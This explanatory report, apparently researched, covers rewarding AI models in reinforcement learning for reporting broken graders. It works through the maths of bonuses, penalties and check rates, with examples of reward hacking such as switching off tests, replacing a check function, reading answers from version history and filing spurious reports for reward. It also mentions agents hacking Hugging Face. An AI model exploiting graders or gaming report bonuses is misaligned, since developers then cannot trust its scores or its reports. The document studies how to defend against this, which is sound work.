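# Paying AI models to report broken graders: how large the bonus must be and how often reports must be checked

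## Why would a model need to be paid to report a broken grader?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program called the *grader* gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers train language models this way on mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a comparison with a known answer, or a second model acting as judge.

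Some graders are *flawed*, meaning that they reward wrong work or reject correct work. The rest are *sound*. A model may notice during training that its grader is flawed, but ordinary training gives it no reason to tell anyone. In 2026, several writers suggested that developers give models extra reward for reports that prove true. But someone has to check the reports, which costs money, and the checks are sometimes wrong.

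### How a score becomes a habit

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup for coding agents, which are models that use tools to work on software. The model gets a description of a problem and a copy of the software, then reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs tests on the result and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

A single reward of 1 or 0 is weak evidence of whether an attempt was good for its task, so the trainer samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO is the best-known method of this kind, and Du and colleagues used a close relative of it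 in their main runs.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Seven are honest and fail, scoring 0, and the eighth scores 1 by switching the tests off. The average is 0.125, so the formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. The update makes cheating more likely and honest effort slightly less likely. If one of the seven had stopped to report that the tests could be switched off, it would also have scored 0 and received the same −0.38. If all eight had cheated, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

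*Paying* a model is therefore shorthand for rewarding its attempts during training. The payment rule matters because it determines which attempts the training update strengthens. The model receives nothing it can spend, and it doesn't have to want reward or even know that there is any.

Researchers can deliberately induce *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a grader's flaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two training environments that do this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one of them, the model can overwrite the tests meant to evaluate its code.

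Accidental flaws also affect the update. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces one in a task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task asked for a warning about an outdated kind of input without specifying the wording, but a hidden test checked for the original programmers' exact sentence. In one group, every attempt added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only that test, so the update favoured matching the sentence over fixing the problem.

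Rewarding wrong answers does not always make them more common, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python exercises with about three tests each. In the first model's runs, the weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that a stricter suite rejected, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. Yet the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps in any of the three models. Zhang interprets this as training selecting mistakes that the models already made, and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. The programs also looked like honest attempts with bugs, which is very different from a model learning to disable the tests.

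### How often graders are flawed

The best-documented cases come from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI companies used to measure coding models. Each problem pairs a bug report from an open-source project with the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. The audit found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. In 18.8%, they checked for functions not requested in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

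One problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of the first kind. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but calls the helper something else fails with an import error.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. These flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates for the set in 2024 to remove such faults.

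OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The agents identified tests that an incomplete fix could pass as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%.

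Both of these test finished models. SWE-Gym is used for training, so a wrong grade directly affects how the model is updated. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge the individual checks in SWE-Gym's tests, and counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that had been written and run. Of 2,001 judged tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. To find out whether tests also accept wrong fixes, the team collected 1,854 distinct passing solutions from a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks that had survived the audit. At least 26.1% of these solutions were wrong, each shown by a counterexample that the team ran, and another 37.3% remained undetermined.

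The incidence table in *LEGO-RL* looks milder at first sight. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the grader wrongly applied the project's own reference fix, which cut the reward loose from the model's work. That is a count of one specific defect, whereas the 55% covers any test that turns away a correct fix. The table's other rates describe what models did before the team installed defences:

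- reading the answer out of the project's version history, 4.6% to 20.5%;
- editing the test files, 2.4% to 19.4%;
- downloading the published fix, 1.9%.

All these figures concern public collections of programming tasks. The rates in companies' private training sets could be higher or lower.

Many developers automatically drop the tasks that a model never solves, but this filter removes little of the effect that flawed tasks have on training. In a 512-task sample of SWE-Gym, 74% of the never-solved tasks rejected correct fixes, against 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. But never-solved tasks produce almost no update to the model anyway. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the filter would discard 40% of the sample's flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups of attempts through which flawed tasks affect the model. Training on audited tasks, by contrast, raised scores on two held-out benchmarks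 by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original tasks. Identifying flawed graders is therefore useful, but audits are a slow way to do it.

The model is sometimes better placed to know that a grader is broken. In another SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI quotes its model GPT-5.2's reasoning on this problem. The model recalled that the web framework Django had gained such a parameter around that version, predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, and added the parameter. It had a clue about the grader, but could score only by using that clue to pass the tests.

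### Four choices and what each one pays

Suppose a model must write a program that finds the shortest way through a maze. The grader loads the program and calls a function named `check_answer` to test it. Because of a setup mistake, a submission can include its own `check_answer`, which replaces the real one. Suppose also that the model can submit an answer or a report, but not both. The model then has four choices, the last of which arises when the grader works correctly.

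| Choice | In the example | Reward when only the score counts | Reward once reports pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Solve the maze and leave `check_answer` alone | h | h |
| Silent exploitation | Submit a `check_answer` that always passes | 1 | X |
| True report | Explain that a submission can replace `check_answer` | 0 | B if a check upholds it, −L if a check wrongly rejects it |
| Spurious report | Make the same claim about a grader that no submission can alter | 0 | B if a check wrongly upholds it, −L if a check rejects it |

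If a model solves such mazes 60% of the time, the values in the third column are 0.6, 1, 0 and 0. Training on the score alone pushes the model to exploit the grader without reporting it, and reporting gets the lowest reward. In the pylint case, honest work does worse than the table suggests, because a correct fix may get no reward.

The letters stand for quantities that a developer can set or estimate. An *episode* is one attempt at a task.

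- **h**, the honest score, is the expected reward for doing the task as intended under a sound grader.
- **X** is the expected payoff of silent exploitation. It equals 1 if nobody ever catches the exploit.
- **B**, the bonus, is the reward for a report that a check upholds.
- **L**, the penalty, is the amount subtracted when a check rejects a report.
- **q**, the check rate, is the probability that somebody verifies a given report.
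- **s** and **v** describe the quality of the check. A check upholds a true report with probability s and a spurious one with probability v, so a perfect check has s = 1 and v = 0.
- **k** belongs to *silent audits*, inspections of episodes in which the model reported nothing. It is the probability that such an audit takes place and catches an exploit.

The last column is an example of what economists call a *mechanism*, a set of rules that specifies what participants may do and what each action earns. Mechanism design is the study of how to write such rules when the participants know things the designer does not. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when the honest action has the highest expected payoff. Here, that means a true report must earn more than X if the grader is flawed, and honest work must earn more than a false report if the grader is sound. A larger B makes the first condition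 easier to meet and the second harder, so the size of the bonus has to be calculated.

### Where the idea comes from

The scheme draws on three informal proposals from 2026. The earliest, from February, would give the model a tool to report that a task is open to cheating and explain how. A committee of judge models would examine each report, and a human would confirm the verdict. If the judges accept the report, the model would score more than it would for passing, perhaps 110%, though the author leaves the number for developers to tune. Developers would also plant some tasks they believe are secure and others with a known flaw. Reports on the first kind would expose over-reporting, and a pass on the second would prompt a check for cheating. The author calls the idea untested but plausible, and expects that outsiders would struggle to test it without help from a leading AI company.

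The other two responded to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In one, the model finishes its work, sees the score the grader would give, and then submits either the answer or a written bug report in its place. An outside evaluator judges whether the score would have been higher than the work deserved. A good report earns more than the answer would have, and a bad one earns a punishment. The developers fix the flaw before they return the model to the task. This author could not run the experiment and asked others to try it.

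The third, an essay from August 2026, argues for a *right of appeal*. According to the essay, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had an impossible task because the files they needed were missing, and they had no way to report this. Under the proposal, a model could suspend a task and claim that it is impossible or ambiguous, or contest the grader's verdict. Each appeal would need evidence that a separate judge can check. The proposal avoids a flat reward for successful appeals, expecting that it would lead to many false ones, and would instead reward the model for accurately stating how likely its appeal is to succeed. The essay is marked as speculative.

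Nobody appears to have published a full test of any of the three. Measurements show that graders are often flawed, at least for public programming tasks, but it is still a conjecture that a bonus would lead models to report the flaws.

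## How large must the bonus be?

The February 2026 proposal, which Dearnaley (2026) made in *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, gives its 110% only as an example. A commenter on *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, the post that lets a model see its score first, warned that the rewards for tasks and for reports might be tricky to weight. OpenAI has also proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, according to Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*

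If every report were checked without error, the bonus would only need to be slightly larger than the reward for a pass. With fewer or less reliable checks, the bonus has to be larger, which also gives the model more reason to report a grader that works. The calculation below is original to this report, since the proposals don't include one. It uses only expected values, and nobody appears to have tested its numbers in training.

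The bonus calculation assumes that the model submits either an answer or a report, that it knows whether the grader is flawed, and that training moves it towards whatever has the highest expected payoff. Gomez's experiment gives some support to the first assumption. Gomez gave eight leading models a tool for reporting problems with the tests, and 98.7% of the reports came from attempts that involved no cheating.

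### Paying only for confirmed reports

Suppose the developer pays a bonus only after a check upholds the report, and pays nothing for a report that nobody checks. A model that reports a real flaw then faces three possible outcomes:

- nobody checks the report, with probability 1 − q, and the model gets 0;
- a check upholds it, with probability qs, and the model gets B;
- a check wrongly rejects it, with probability q(1 − s), and the model loses L.

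The expected payoff is the sum of these, and it has to be at least as large as the payoff of silent exploitation:

q[sB − (1 − s)L] ≥ X

A spurious report leads to the same three outcomes, except that a check upholds it with probability v instead of s. Honest work under a sound grader has to pay at least as much:

h ≥ q[vB − (1 − v)L]

Solving each condition for B gives a floor and a ceiling for the bonus.

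Floor: B ≥ [X/q + (1 − s)L] / s

Ceiling: B ≤ [h/q + (1 − v)L] / v

At either limit the model is indifferent, so a developer would want to leave some margin from both. A true report must also earn more than honest work does under the flawed grader. The floor already guarantees this when X = 1, the highest score available. If silent audits push X below the score honest work earns under that grader, that score replaces X in the floor.

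Without a penalty for rejected reports, the minimum bonus is X/(qs). If an exploit is worth 1 and checks uphold 90% of true reports, the bonus must be at least 1.11 when the developer checks every report, 2.22 when it checks half, and 11.1 when it checks one in ten. Dearnaley's 110% bonus falls just short even if the developer checks every report. It would be enough if checks upheld at least 91% of true reports, or about 95% if the model also lost 1 point for a rejected report.

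Dividing each payment by the check rate is a standard way to make occasional payments match regular ones on average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies this method to audits of suspicious answers during GRPO training. One of its audit designs divides the correction to an answer's reward by the probability of auditing that answer, so the expected correction is the same as if the developer had audited every answer.

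An experiment on a similar choice gives some evidence for the floor. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer that a function was buggy and supply an input that made it fail, which a program could confirm, or it could answer that the function was correct, which the reward did not check. The unchecked answer always earned a reward of b, while a bug claim earned r if the check accepted its evidence, which happened with probability p. Comparing pr with b has the same form as comparing qsB with X.

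Bottman and Oblomkov ran this kind of test in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr greater than b ended with the model almost never giving the honest answer. In two conditions, some runs with pr slightly below b also recovered, because the models got better at producing valid evidence during training. A reporting scheme could benefit similarly if models learned to write reports that checks uphold more often, since a higher s lowers the floor.

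### When the floor is above the ceiling

A workable bonus exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Multiplying both by sv gives

v[X/q + (1 − s)L] ≤ s[h/q + (1 − v)L]

and collecting the terms in L gives, for s greater than v,

qL ≥ (vX − sh) / (s − v)

The result is a minimum, independent of the bonus, for qL, the check rate multiplied by the penalty. If a developer's qL is below this minimum, no bonus will work.

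Suppose the model solves a hard task honestly 5% of the time, an exploit is worth 1, and checks uphold 90% of true reports and 20% of spurious ones. The share of reports checked, multiplied by the penalty, must then be at least (0.2 − 0.045)/0.7, or 0.221. A developer who checks a quarter of all reports therefore needs a penalty of at least 0.886.

| Penalty (L) | Floor for B | Ceiling for B | Workable bonus |
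|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.44 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.886 | 4.54 | 4.54 | about 4.54 only |
| 2 | 4.67 | 9.00 | 4.67 to 9.00 |

The penalty helps because it falls mostly on spurious reports. In this example, each extra point of penalty raises the floor by 0.11 and the ceiling by 4. If checks upheld only half of true reports, each point would raise the floor by 1, so the range between floor and ceiling would widen less.

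The smallest possible penalty is impractical because even a slight error in estimating s or v would leave no workable bonus. With a penalty of 2 and a bonus of 5, a true report is worth 1.075 and a spurious one −0.15. With these values, honest work remains the better choice until the false acceptance rate reaches about 31%.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) find a similar relationship in rewards for human whistleblowers. In *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, they conclude that a severe risk of retaliation calls for larger rewards, that larger rewards call for tougher sanctions against fraudulent reports, and that reward programmes aren't viable where courts are imprecise or sanctions are mild. For a model, the score it gives up by reporting corresponds to retaliation, and s − v corresponds to the court's precision. The minimum qL rises as the exploit becomes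 more valuable and as s − v shrinks.

*A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, finds that the optimal reward can rise or fall as the risk of false reports increases. The inequalities give a crude version of this result. If the developer uses the smallest sufficient penalty, the required bonus in the example rises slowly with v, from 4.54 at v = 0.2 to 4.95 at v = 0.5. But if the developer won't set a penalty above 5, no bonus works once v passes 0.52, so the sensible bonus falls to zero.

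### Why hard tasks are the most tempting

The honest score h appears in the existence condition with a minus sign, so a lower h requires more checking or a heavier penalty. With the same checks as before, the minimum qL is 0.286 for a task the model never solves, 0.157 for one it solves 10% of the time, 0.029 at 20%, and zero above 22%. A model that solves the maze 60% of the time has little reason to risk a false report, so a developer who checks a quarter of reports can set the bonus anywhere from 4.44 to 12 without a penalty.

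In general, a developer doesn't need a penalty if h/X is at least v/s. The check rate doesn't affect this condition, because checking more often lowers the floor and the ceiling in the same proportion.

This is a problem for a developer who wants to use one bonus and one penalty for a whole collection of tasks, since they must work even for the hardest sound task. The developer can't exclude the tasks that the model never solves, because most of those in Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym sample had flawed tests, which makes them the tasks most worth reporting. Keeping them would also mean keeping sound tasks on which honest work earns almost nothing.

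A check that never upholds a spurious report (v = 0) removes the difficulty. Such a report earns −qL, which can't exceed the honest score, so the developer needs no penalty and the bonus has no ceiling. Tasks with h = 0 are a small exception, because an unpenalized spurious report ties with honest work there, but a tiny penalty breaks the tie. Even without a ceiling in theory, some bonuses may be unsafe in training. Bottman and Oblomkov used a check that no false bug claim could pass, and large rewards still led models to call correct programs buggy.

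### How much can a model's honesty contribute?

Models sometimes report problems without any payment. Gomez tested eight models on nine programming problems with defective tests, running each model five times per problem under each set of instructions. The models cheated in 23.6% of attempts when they had no way to report. A reporting tool alone reduced this to 15.0%, and a tool and a written policy against cheating together reduced it to 5.3%.

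Some models will report a broken grader for less reward than they would get by exploiting it, so a finished model may not need a bonus as high as the floor. During training, however, a report that earns less than an exploit scores below the model's own attempts that cheat, and the update weakens reporting. Gomez didn't train any of the models, so the experiment can't show how long they would keep reporting without a bonus during training. Gomez also didn't offer the tool on problems with sound tests, so the rate of false reports is unknown.

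### Paying unchecked reports on trust

The bonuses above are large because most true reports earn nothing. A developer could instead pay every report immediately and take the money back, with a penalty, if a check rejects it. The model then keeps B unless a check goes against it, in which case its reward changes from B to −L, a loss of B + L. A spurious report is worth

B − q(1 − v)(B + L)

Honest work pays at least as much if

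q ≥ (B − h) / [(1 − v)(B + L)]

With Dearnaley's bonus of 1.1, an honest score of 0.2 on the task, and a check that never upholds a spurious report, the developer must check 82% of reports if there is no penalty, 43% if the penalty is 1, and 15% if it is 5.

*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) proves a general result of the same kind. In its model, people report private information, and a possibly faulty device catches a lie with some probability. Lying isn't worthwhile if that probability multiplied by the fine is at least the largest possible gain. If the fine is ten times that gain, the designer needs to catch a lie only one time in ten. For a spurious report paid on trust, the fine corresponds to B + L and the gain to B − h.

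Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that anyone could enforce the very large fines that allow very few checks. A developer has no such problem, because a penalty in training is only a number subtracted from a reward. But the penalty also falls on true reports that a check wrongly rejects. For a true report to beat exploitation, the check rate must satisfy

q ≤ (B − X) / [(1 − s)(B + L)]

This is an upper limit. If checks uphold 90% of true reports and an exploit is worth 1, the developer in the last example can check 82% to 91% of reports if there is no penalty, 43% to 48% if the penalty is 1, and 15% to 16% if the penalty is 5. Checking more than that makes honest reporting too risky.

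Combining the two limits on q gives a minimum bonus that no penalty can reduce:

B ≥ [(1 − v)X − (1 − s)h] / (s − v)

The threshold for the bonus is 1.09 in this example, so a bonus of 1.1 is just large enough. For the hard task in the table, where h is 0.05 and checks uphold 20% of spurious reports, the threshold is 1.14, so a bonus of 1.1 paid on trust would fail at every check rate.

### What the two payment rules cost

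Paying on trust looks cheaper because the bonus is so much smaller. The saving in checks is mostly an illusion. Under both rules, a true report is worth more than a spurious one by q(s − v)(B + L). A true report must earn at least X and a spurious one at most h, so this difference must be at least X − h. The check rate therefore has the same lower limit under both:

q ≥ (X − h) / [(s − v)(B + L)]

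For the hard task, a developer who checks a quarter of reports needs the bonus plus the penalty, B + L, to be at least 5.43. Most of that sum is the bonus if the developer pays on confirmation, and the penalty if the developer pays on trust.

| Reward for a report | Paid on confirmation | Paid on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks it | 0 | 1.14 |
| A check upholds it | 4.54 | 1.14 |
| A check rejects it | −0.89 | −4.29 |
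| Expected payoff if true | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected payoff if spurious | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both rules also require the same amount of checking. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 tasks, 30% of which have flawed graders, with eight attempts per task. If every attempt at a flawed task produces a true report and no other attempt produces a report, there are 2,400 reports. Checking a quarter of them means 600 checks under either rule.

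If the checkers fall behind and stop checking, payment on confirmation gives every report zero, and the model goes back to exploiting flaws. Payment on trust still gives every report 1.14, including the false ones. On the hard task, that is more than twenty times the reward for honest work, so false reports could spread quickly until somebody noticed. A developer who is unsure of keeping up with the checks therefore has good reason to pay only on confirmation.

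Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in their logic puzzles, where a model could prove either of two answers. When they paid only for answers with a valid proof, models gave the honest answer in 90% to 99.5% of the cases that tested honesty. When they also paid for one of the answers without proof, models could drift into giving that answer regardless of the facts. These runs had no random checks or penalties, so they compare requiring proof with paying on trust and don't test any scheme in between.

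### Large, rare payments in training

In theory, a developer can halve the checks by doubling the stakes, but training may not respond in proportion. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a flawed judging model. They audited a random share of answers using better judges and fined those that had scored far higher than they deserved. The audit rate times the fine was always 1. Two other judging models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

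The trained model won 66.6% of comparisons with no audits, 67.2% when Wang and colleagues audited 2% of answers with a fine of 50, and 71.4% when they audited 20% with a fine of 5. They attribute part of the difference between the two audit schemes to the size of individual updates. With the rare large fines, the most extreme advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 for the frequent small ones, so a few answers dominated each update. Frequent audits also made the model's rewards more accurate, but a run with audits and no fines suggested that this explained only part of the gain. The experiment did not include reports, but giving a bonus of 11 for one report in ten could plausibly let a few answers dominate in the same way.

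Wang and colleagues did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, which keeps advantages from becoming extreme but can make the size of the bonus irrelevant. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at a flawed task, seven exploit the flaw for a reward of 1 and one reports it. The report's advantage is +2.65 if it earns more than 1 and −2.65 if it earns less, regardless of the amount. With q = 0.25 and s = 0.9, the report is checked and confirmed only 22.5% of the time, so its average advantage is about −1.46 whether the bonus is 5 or 500.

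Large penalties can lose their effect in the same way. Suppose seven honest attempts at a hard but sound task all fail, and the eighth files a spurious report. The developer checks 15% of reports, pays for the rest without checking, and sets the penalty at 5. The spurious report gets a normalized advantage of +2.65 in 85% of cases and −2.65 in the rest, so training strengthens it on average. The size of a payment matters more in mixed groups, but a reporting scheme has to start when reports are rare.

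Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this. The sign of the report's average advantage then depends on its expected payoff, as the inequalities assume. Bottman and Oblomkov used this version, and note that the division moves the point at which honesty becomes the better strategy. A developer who keeps the division would need a lone true report to be confirmed more than half the time, which requires checking at least 56% of reports when s is 0.9.

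### A free second attempt

If the judge models rejected an occasional report, Dearnaley would not update the model. The model would get the same task again, with a notice that reporting is no longer available. The judges would check the new answer for the exploit the model had described, and using it would bring a severe penalty.

A good reason to be lenient with rejected reports is that judges sometimes reject true ones, and penalizing those makes reporting less attractive. If judges uphold 90% of true reports, a penalty of 1 raises the smallest workable bonus from 1.11 to 1.22. Giving the model a second attempt instead of a penalty keeps the minimum at about 1.11 for a task where honest work scores 0.05, assuming it scores the same on the retry.

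The difficulty is with sound graders. A spurious report earns B if the judges wrongly accept it, and otherwise leaves the model with a fresh attempt worth h. Its expected payoff is

vB + (1 − v)h

The expected reward for a spurious report exceeds the honest score h by v(B − h), where B is the bonus and v is the judges' false acceptance rate. This is positive whenever the bonus is larger than the honest score and the judges ever accept a spurious report. With a bonus of 1.1 and a 20% false acceptance rate, a spurious report on the hard task is worth 0.26, compared with 0.05 for honest work. On the maze it is worth 0.70 instead of 0.60. Better judges shrink the advantage but don't remove it. If they accept one spurious report in a hundred, the gain on the hard task is about 0.01, which might be too small to stand out from the noise in training.

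The way training assigns credit makes matters worse, because updates can strengthen the habit of filing spurious reports but never directly weaken it. An accepted spurious report makes such reports more likely, as long as the bonus exceeds the group's average reward. A rejected one leads to no update, and the retry's reward applies only to the retry.

Dearnaley anticipates that models may gamble on judges' mistakes, and would penalise a model with a history of rejected reports. Under the inequalities, the penalty must average at least v(B − h)/(1 − v) over all rejected reports, including those the developer forgives. For the hard task that is 0.26, so a developer that penalises one rejected report in ten must make each penalty about 2.6.

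A history is awkward to use in training, however, because the model makes many attempts in parallel and each update depends on the rewards of particular attempts. The developer could track the share of rejected reports across a batch and start subtracting penalties when it passes a limit. False reporting would then probably grow until the share reached that limit, and stay near it.

The secure tasks that Dearnaley would plant could also deter false reports. If the model reported one, the developer could impose a large penalty or temporarily remove the option to report. This doesn't depend on the judges being right. If 5% of the sound tasks were planted and the model couldn't recognise them, a penalty of about 3.9 for reporting one would cancel the gain from false reports on the hard task, even if the developer didn't penalise any other rejected report.

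## Which claims should be checked, and how often?

In the inequalities so far, every report has the same chance q of being checked. A developer can also choose which claims to check, and choosing well makes the same budget go further. Economists call the general problem *costly state verification*. One party knows a fact, the other can learn it only by paying for a check, and the two agree in advance when to check and what to pay for each outcome.

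### Why a lender audits only defaults

Firms often borrow through bonds that pay a fixed amount, although investors could share the risk by taking more in good years and less in bad ones. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, attributes this to the cost of audits. In the model, only the firm knows its project's return unless somebody pays for an audit, which reveals the return exactly.

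The firm will then report honestly only if the contract meets two conditions. The payment must be the same whenever there is no audit, because a firm that could choose among several unaudited payments would always choose the smallest. When there is an audit, the firm must pay less in total than that fixed amount, or it would never ask for one. Townsend proves, under some further assumptions, that the best contract of this kind audits only returns below a threshold.

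Suppose a lender advances 40 for a project that returns 20, 100 or 150 with equal probability, and an audit costs the lender 6. The borrower promises to repay 53. If the borrower reports a return of 20, the lender audits and takes everything the project returned. The lender receives 53 two times in three and 14 after the audit cost otherwise, which averages 40. A borrower who earned 150 gains nothing by reporting 100, because the repayment is 53 either way.

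The lender audits one loan in three, at an average cost of 2 per loan. If the lender took a fixed share of the return instead, the borrower would save money by claiming any lower return, so the lender would have to audit claims of 100 as well as claims of 20. Audits would then cost an average of 4 per loan, and the borrower would keep 46 instead of 48.

A model that reports a flawed grader is like a borrower who claims a bad year, because both ask for better treatment than the ordinary rule gives. But a borrower who makes no such claim pays in full, while a model that reports nothing may still get a full score from an exploit. A model that gets a high score without reporting a flaw is implicitly claiming to have solved the task.

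| What the model submits | What it can earn | What a check could find |
|---|---|---|
| A report | B | A spurious report |
| An answer with a high score and no report | 1 | An exploit |
| An answer with a low score and no report | Little or nothing | No dishonest gain |

A developer who checks only reports leaves an equally favourable claim unchecked. Developers don't need to check low scores to deter dishonesty, though doing so might reveal a grader that rejects correct work.

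Townsend's conditions for honesty apply to training, but his optimal contract doesn't. A lender loses whatever it lets a borrower keep, so the best contract balances that loss against the cost of audits. A developer loses nothing by giving a model reward, which matters only through the behaviour it strengthens.

### Checking at random and rewarding the truthful

The lender doesn't need to audit every default. A borrower who earned 100 keeps 47 by being honest. By claiming to have earned only 20, the borrower would keep 80 if not audited and nothing if audited, so a 41% chance of an audit is enough to deter lying. The average cost of audits falls from 2 to about 0.8. Townsend shows that random audits can improve on auditing every default in a similar example with two possible returns, and calls this a major criticism of the simpler scheme.

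It is harder to avoid auditing with certainty when returns can take any value in a range. Some borrowers then earn barely more than they owe, so they keep almost nothing if they are honest and have almost nothing to lose by lying. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that an efficient scheme uses non-random audits exactly when it collects what a debt contract would. A model facing a task it almost never solves resembles the borrower with almost nothing to lose.

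*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies how to extract payments from people whose wealth is hidden. Its examples include a tax collector and a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. In an efficient scheme, people who report more wealth pay more and face fewer audits, and nobody audits the highest report. Some people also get a refund when an audit finds they told the truth.

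Their worked example has three levels of wealth. Half the people have 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. A liar whom an audit catches loses everything. If the collector can't pay out more than a person handed over, the scheme that raises the most after audit costs is:

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
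|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | — |

A person with 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. Claiming 2 would leave them 1 with probability 0.8, and claiming 1 would leave them 2 with probability 0.4. Both lies average 0.8, so neither gains anything. A person with 2 hands over everything but gets it all back one time in five. The refund lets the collector demand more at first without raising the average payment, which makes claiming 2 less attractive to liars, who never get the refund.

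Border and Sobel note that the argument for the refund still holds when people dislike risk, a case Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png analysed. Border was less sure of the refund as policy, and told Caltech's magazine that it might not be fair to give rebates to some truthful taxpayers and not others. This concern doesn't apply to training a model, although random rewards do make the model's updates noisier.

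Kattwinkel and Preusser add that the collector should refund people without an audit only after raising the refund for people whom an audit shows to be honest to its maximum, because liars can also collect an unaudited refund. For reports of broken graders, this suggests setting separate payments for reports that nobody checks, reports that a check upholds, and reports that a check rejects.

The check rate has a lower limit that depends on B + L, whatever an unchecked report earns. The developer can therefore set the bonus and the penalty as high as is safe, and adjust the unchecked payment until a true report is worth as much as an exploit. Take the hard task again, where honest work earns 0.05, an exploit is worth 1, and checks uphold 90% of true reports and 20% of spurious ones. If neither the bonus nor the penalty may exceed 2, the lowest workable check rates are:

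| Payment rule | Unchecked | Upheld | Rejected | Check rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on confirmation | 0 | 2 | −0.39 | 57% |
| Paid on trust | 1.14 | 1.14 | −2 | 43% |
| Three separate payments | 0.69 | 2 | −2 | 34% |

Under the third rule, a true report earns 1.6 on average if somebody checks it and 0.69 otherwise, so a truthful model earns more when it is checked, as in Border and Sobel's scheme. These rates are calculated, and nobody appears to have tried such a rule in training.

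### What if the developer can't pay more than a pass?

Some developers may want to keep every reward between 0 and 1. Economists have studied a similar restriction in problems where nobody can pay or fine anyone. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) considered an owner who must give a good to one of several people who want it. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) describes the solution. The owner picks a favoured person in advance, and that person gets the good unless someone else claims a value above a threshold. In that case, the good goes to whoever has the highest value minus the cost of a check.

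*Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) restates the problem with one person who may receive the good and an owner who may keep it. Suppose keeping the good is worth 8 to the owner, and giving it away is worth anything from 0 to 20 with equal probability. Only the other person knows the exact value of giving it away. If a check costs 2, the owner should check every claim of 10 or more, give the good away if the claim is true, and otherwise keep it. On average, this gains the owner 2.5 more than always keeping the good. If a check costs 4, the best checking rule gains only 1.6, while giving the good away without any check gains 2.

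In this model, honesty requires that telling the truth give a person at least as high a chance of getting the good as any other claim gives of getting it without being checked. A reward between 0 and 1 can stand in for that chance. If every report earns 1 unless a perfect check rejects it, a spurious report earns 1 − q on average, so the developer needs q to be at least 1 − h. The developer must therefore check at least 95% of reports on the hard task and 40% on a maze that the AI model solves 60% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because an owner has only one good to give, while a developer can reward any number of attempts.

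Erlanson and Kleiner apply the same approach to a group decision, such as whether to adopt a new policy. People can either vote or make a specific claim, which carries more weight. The organiser subtracts the cost of a check from the weight of each claim, and checks a claim only if it changes the decision, because a lie that doesn't change the decision gains the liar nothing.

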